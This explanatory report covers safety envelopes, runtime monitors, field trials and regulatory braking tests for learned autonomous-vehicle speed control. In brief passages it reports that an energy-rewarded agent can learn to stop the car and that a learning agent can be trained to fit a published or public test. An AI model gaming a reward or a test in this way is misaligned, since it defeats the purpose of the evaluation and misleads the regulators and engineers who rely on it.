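If the gap falls below this distance, the ego vehicle must brake at 4 m/s² or more after the response time, until the gap is safe again or the vehicle has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that starts at a safe distance and obeys this rule never hits the car ahead, as long as the car ahead does not reverse or brake harder than B. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the distance rules, including the one for cars approaching each other in the same lane.

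The answer depends heavily on the numbers that go into it.

| Change to the example | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| The ego vehicle can also brake at 8 m/s² | 12.8 m |
| It takes 1 second to respond | 56.5 m |
| A wet road halves both braking rates | 70.5 m |
| The car ahead is already stationary | 65.4 m |

At 20 m/s, 40.4 metres is a headway of two seconds. The car-following agent that Zhu and colleagues trained tends to keep 1.3 seconds, or 26 metres at this speed, so this envelope would override it almost constantly. With the stronger brakes in the second row, the envelope would hardly ever intervene. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these values, because the values determine what a driver may assume about everyone else. A very high value for B is the safest choice, but it makes the car treat all traffic ahead as stationary.

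### What holds anywhere and what depends on the map

The RSS formula works on any layout, curved or straight, because it measures distance along the lane. Its inputs change with the road, though. A car slows less effectively downhill, and in a bend its tyres have less grip left for braking.

Safe speed also depends on visibility. If a bend hides everything beyond 40 metres, a stationary car might be just out of sight, and with the original figures the ego vehicle can stop for it only from 54 km/h or less. An envelope based only on detected vehicles would allow a higher speed. RSS has a separate rule about caution where visibility is limited.

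Safety rules at junctions depend much more on the map, because paths cross and one has priority. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a T-junction with a stop sign on the side road. A rule based only on distances would make cars on the main road slow down whenever someone approached from the side. RSS therefore needs information about which route has priority. It lets a car without priority pull out if the car with priority can still stop in time.

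The same principle can be applied to an unprotected left turn. Suppose an oncoming driver is travelling at 15 m/s, takes one second to respond, might accelerate at 2 m/s² during that second, and then brakes at 4 m/s². That driver needs up to 52 metres to stop. In the earlier example, the turning car needed a gap of 58 metres to clear a 15-metre junction and 75 metres to clear a 25-metre one. The stopping distance depends only on the oncoming car, so it is the same at both junctions.

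The envelope is easy to move to a new town because it doesn't need the junction's width, but it relies on the other driver to brake. Tang and colleagues trained their agent among drivers who ignored it or accelerated, and the envelope would give little protection against them. A designer could also require a gap long enough to clear the junction, but the envelope would then need the junction's width. If the map wrongly gives the ego vehicle priority, the envelope will allow the move it was meant to prevent.

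RSS also restricts some useful manoeuvres. The agent that Chen and colleagues trained briefly accelerated towards a braking car to make room for a truck behind. RSS never requires a car to speed up for a vehicle behind it, because that could conflict with the duty to brake for the car in front. It forbids speeding up once the front gap is unsafe and the response time has passed.

### Braking before the limit

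A rule that does nothing until the gap is too small and then brakes firmly makes for an uncomfortable ride. A control barrier function, as in the safety filters that Yu, Li and their colleagues used, can tighten the limit gradually. In continuous time, its condition on the safety margin h is

rate of change of h ≥ −κ·h

where κ is a positive constant.

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, a natural choice is the gap minus the braking distance, h = s − v²/(2b). The gap s shrinks at speed v, and the braking distance changes at a rate of v·a/b, where a is now the car's acceleration. Putting these into the condition and rearranging gives

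a ≤ b·(κ·h/v − 1)

A car travelling at v = 20 m/s with maximum braking b = 4 m/s² needs 50 metres to stop. With κ = 0.5 per second, the filter lets a car at that speed accelerate at up to 1 m/s² when it is 100 metres from the obstacle. At 90 metres the car may not accelerate, at 70 metres it must brake at 2 m/s² or more, and at 50 metres it must brake at the full 4 m/s². If the agent is already braking hard enough, the filter changes nothing.

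The guarantee assumes that the car can always brake at 4 m/s² and that the brakes act at once. On ice, the car could satisfy the condition at every moment and still be unable to brake that hard when it needed to. A filter for real roads therefore has to account for the brake delay and use a cautious estimate of grip. RSS and barrier functions also can't prevent a collision with an obstacle the sensors have missed.

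### Monitors for unfamiliar situations

A runtime monitor checks the system as it drives and raises an alarm when something seems wrong. Many monitors look for inputs unlike those in training. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, argue that this is the wrong thing to detect. They trained a small network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed the pole's mass and length and the strength of gravity. Many of these changes made the inputs very unlike those in training, but the network still kept the pole up. In a new town almost everything is slightly unfamiliar, so such a monitor might raise alarms constantly.

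Their own monitor predicts danger instead. It uses the last five time steps to predict the car's path over the next five, then subtracts a required safe distance from the smallest distance to any obstacle along that path. It raises an alarm if this margin is smaller than an allowance for prediction errors.

The allowance adapts as the car drives. With a target of 10% misses, each miss lowers an internal setting by 0.0045, which enlarges the allowance, and each success raises the setting by 0.0005, which reduces it. Nine successes cancel one miss, so over a long run the monitor misses about 10% of the time, however strange the surroundings are. The guarantee is weaker over a short run, because the bound on the miss rate is 10% plus 21/n for a run of n steps, or 20.5% for 200 steps. The misses can also cluster where they do most harm, and Lin and colleagues report sudden drops in performance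 at places such as sharp corners.

The tests of the monitor used two simulated cars trained by reinforcement learning to steer at constant throttle, whereas a speed-only agent controls throttle and brake but does not steer. One was a small model car in a corridor, guided by 21 lidar rays. The other was a racing car that had trained with one other vehicle on the track. The table shows recall (the share of dangerous situations that the monitor caught) and precision (the share of its alarms that were justified) for the most severe version of each change.

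| Unfamiliar setting | Prediction alone | With the adaptive allowance | With allowance and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model car, five lidar rays missing | 48% / 100% | 56% / 92% | 94% / 76% |
| Model car, noisy lidar | 79% / 97% | 96% / 61% | 98% / 79% |
| Racing car, up to five other cars | 82% / 71% | 97% / 54% | 98% / 59% |

The best results, in the last column, come after the monitor was retrained on examples from the new setting that it had predicted badly. On its first encounter with the broken lidar, it would have caught only 56% of the dangers. It was also given exact information about the map and every obstacle, so these tests leave out the perception errors that are most likely in a new town.

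Five steps is a short warning. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres in five steps but needs 24 metres to stop when braking at 4 m/s². A monitor for a road car would have to predict several seconds ahead, where predictions are less accurate.

Precision would fall further on ordinary roads, because danger is much rarer there than in these tests. Suppose 100 seconds in every million are dangerous, and a monitor catches 98 of them but gives a false alarm in 0.1% of the safe seconds. It will raise about 1,000 false alarms and 98 correct ones, so fewer than one alarm in ten will be correct.

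### When the car brakes for nothing

The obvious objection to all these safeguards is that they can cause needless braking, which can injure people. In 2026 the news site TechCrunch examined injury reports that employers had filed with the US workplace-safety agency for 2024 and 2025. According to Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers*, it found more than 20 injuries to people working in the robotaxi companies' vehicles, some of which were ordinary Toyota Highlanders fitted with sensors. The injuries included sprains, back pain and whiplash, and many resulted from hard braking or sudden changes of direction.

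Mogg (2026) reports in *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* that one test driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after a Waymo vehicle braked for no known reason. Zoox drivers described repeated abrupt braking, sometimes for debris that was not there. Some stops happened because an internal problem shut down the automated system, which Zoox calls a "nogo" event. Waymo replied that safety is its priority and pointed to tens of millions of miles driven with human operators. Zoox said that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that the injuries were few for the distance driven.

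These vehicles steer as well as brake, and the reports don't show how many of the stops came from a safety override rather than from the main driving software. The "nogo" events are the closest match. The reports also give no injury rate, because the mileage and injury figures cover different periods. They do show that braking by default when in doubt can cause harm, even when nothing hits the car.

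A car that brakes suddenly can be hit from behind. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the US road-safety regulator opened an investigation after motorcycles ran into the back of two Zoox vehicles that had braked suddenly. According to *谷歌亚马逊自动驾驶翻车！安全员变身试验品* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Zoox recalled 258 vehicles in March 2025 to correct their braking, and the regulator later closed the case because a software update had solved the problem.

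How hard the override brakes can determine whether the car behind hits it. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, 20 metres apart, and the driver behind reacts after one second and brakes at 6 m/s². The rear car needs 53 metres to stop. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 25 metres, so the rear car has only 45 metres and hits it at 36 km/h. If the front car brakes at 4 m/s², the gap never falls below 14 metres.

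An envelope should therefore intervene early and brake only as hard as the situation requires, keeping full force for confirmed emergencies. Its designers should also test it in situations that don't call for braking. Chae and colleagues tested their agent this way by including pedestrians who stayed at the roadside, and an envelope or monitor needs the same test over far more driving.

### Why a good simulator is not enough

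A simulator can model the car, the sensors or the people inaccurately. If real brakes take 0.3 seconds longer to act than simulated ones, a car at 50 km/h travels about another 4 metres before it slows. Engineers can measure that delay on a test track and correct the simulator. It is much harder to measure how other drivers will respond to the controller.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that validating a simulator against one driving policy does not validate it for another. Suppose a simulator predicts one policy's crash rate almost perfectly, but a new version of the policy occasionally does something odd that confuses human drivers and leads to a crash. The simulator may not model this confusion, because the old policy never caused it, and the new version would then look as safe as the old one in simulation.

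Reinforcement learning makes this problem worse because training keeps changing the policy to favour behaviour that scores well in the simulator, such as pushing in among drivers who always give way. Tang and colleagues found that even moving their agent to another simulator, CARLA, made it crash far more often at its less cautious settings.

Showing that a controller is safe through road testing alone takes enormous distances. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human rate at one fatal crash per million hours, so showing that a controller even matches it would take more than a million hours, or 30 million miles at 30 mph, and any change to the software would restart the count. They offer RSS as an alternative because its proof of safety doesn't depend on miles driven. That is a good argument for the envelope, but the proof covers only the driving decisions. Mobileye's approach to sensing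 still relies on recorded driving data and on at least two independent systems to detect each object.

### A hundred cars near Nashville

The largest real-road trial of learned speed control addressed traffic jams rather than emergency braking. The CIRCLES Consortium, a group of universities, put 100 specially equipped Nissan Rogues with volunteer drivers on Interstate 24 near Nashville between 14 and 18 November 2022, according to Vanderbilt University's *AI-powered cruise control system may pave the way to fuel efficiency*. The consortium worked with Nissan and the Tennessee transport department, and built on an earlier closed-track study with a single controlled car.

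*Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025) describes an effort to smooth out stop-and-go waves, which form in dense traffic when one driver brakes slightly, the next brakes a little harder, and so on until cars further back stop. A car that leaves extra room and slows down gently can absorb part of the wave. The paper reports that the cars used only basic sensor data and did not need central control.

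The agents learned in a fast simulator built from recorded traffic, with a reward for saving energy while keeping traffic moving. Rewarding energy savings can lead an agent to stop the car, because a parked car uses very little fuel. *Scaling RL for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), another account of the project, describes two remedies. The designers set thresholds that ruled out unsafe behaviour and penalised the agent for fuel used by the human drivers behind it. In simulation, the agents kept slightly larger gaps than people do, and total fuel use fell by up to about 20% in the heaviest congestion, with the agents controlling fewer than 5% of the cars.

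In the road test, the researchers estimated energy savings of 15% to 20% around the controlled cars, and the waves became smaller. These savings are close to the best simulated result, which is encouraging for the move from simulation to real roads. The estimate is less certain than a simulated one because nobody can replay the same rush hour without the 100 cars. The wider control system could combine a planner that suggested target speeds with different controllers in individual cars, so some of the savings may not come from the learned policy.

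The learned policy had a limited task because it worked through or alongside ordinary adaptive cruise control, people steered and could take over, and the motorway had no pedestrians or oncoming traffic. The simulator was built from recordings made on the same interstate, so the trial tested the policy in real cars but not on a new road layout.

The trial also provides very little evidence about collision rates. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues give a figure of about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for American drivers. By the rule of three, the controlled cars would have to drive about 2.5 million km without a crash to show with 95% confidence that they crash no more often. Each of the 100 cars would have had to drive about 25,000 km during the five-day trial.

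### Official braking tests in 2026

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has one standard for automatic emergency braking and another for the brakes themselves. Neither tests whether a driverless car chooses a sensible gap for a left turn.

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127 requires automatic emergency braking systems to work at up to 90 mph (145 km/h) and to avoid hitting cars and pedestrians in track tests at increasing speeds. The amended text, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), requires most new cars to comply by September 2029. When NHTSA issued the rule in 2024, it expected the standard to save at least 360 lives a year.

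On 24 November 2026 the agency proposed moving the deadline to September 2031. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, NHTSA says the technology has progressed less than expected. In preliminary tests, 2025 models could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in poor light. The agency is also asking for data on false braking. In *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, Perez (2026) quotes a road-safety group that calls the delay unnecessary and hard to reconcile with the government's effort to speed up driverless cars, which also depend on automatic braking.

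FMVSS No. 135 covers the brakes themselves and assumes that a person presses a pedal. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping the pedal requirement for vehicles that no human will drive. These vehicles would still have to stop within the same distances, in tests adapted to cars without pedals. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, this ensures that a vehicle can stop when commanded, and separate rules for how automated vehicles perform in real driving are still in development. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) noted in June that the agency had not yet proposed any. NHTSA also withdrew its plan for AV STEP, a voluntary national oversight programme, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*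 (2026).

Many other countries use United Nations vehicle regulations. UN Regulation No. 152 tests emergency braking in cars, using a stationary car, a slower car and a pedestrian dummy that crosses at walking pace. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which control both speed and steering. For a slower car that cuts in, it sets the limit of what the system must avoid with a formula. Among other conditions, the system must prevent the crash if

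TTC > closing speed/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

when the other car enters the lane. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the limit is about 1.2 seconds. This is the same calculation as the reaction time plus v/(2a) for a stationary obstacle, with braking at 6 m/s² and a delay of 0.35 seconds.

Manufacturers design cars for the tests run by Euro NCAP, a European organisation that gives new cars star ratings but does not regulate them. Chae and colleagues checked their braking agent with one of these tests. The tests include one in which a child steps out from behind parked cars and one in which a car turns across the path of an oncoming car. The turning test is the closest to the unprotected left turn, but it checks whether the system stops a driver who is about to turn too early, not whether an agent can find and use a safe gap.

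### Published tests and hidden ones

Regulators have good reasons to publish their tests. A manufacturer can check a design before mass production, different laboratories can repeat the result, and a company whose car fails can see why. US law also requires vehicle safety standards to be objective, which would make it difficult to fail a car on a secret test.

A learning agent can be trained on a published test, just as it can be trained on a public test town. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object to scenario-based testing in general, because passing a list of scenarios is weak evidence about situations that are not on the list. Engineers can also tune the thresholds of a conventional emergency braking system to a test, but a network trained on millions of repetitions can fit the test's details much more closely.

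Hidden tests like those of the CARLA Leaderboard protect against this, but they become less effective with repeated use because developers learn something from each result. A compromise is to publish the range of conditions and draw the tests at random after the developer has submitted the final software. The rule for cut-ins in Regulation No. 157 already suits this approach because its formula defines which crashes are avoidable at any closing speed. If the software passes 300 independent draws without a failure, its failure rate over that range is probably below 1%.

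The range of test conditions would have to include the road layout. Official braking tests mostly vary the speed and the target on a flat, dry track. To test a speed-only agent on new layouts, the organisers could also randomly choose the junction's width, the bend's radius and the distance at which a building hides oncoming traffic. They could run most of these tests in a simulator and repeat a random sample on a track with movable barriers and dummy cars. Comparing the two sets of results would also show how far the simulator can be trusted.
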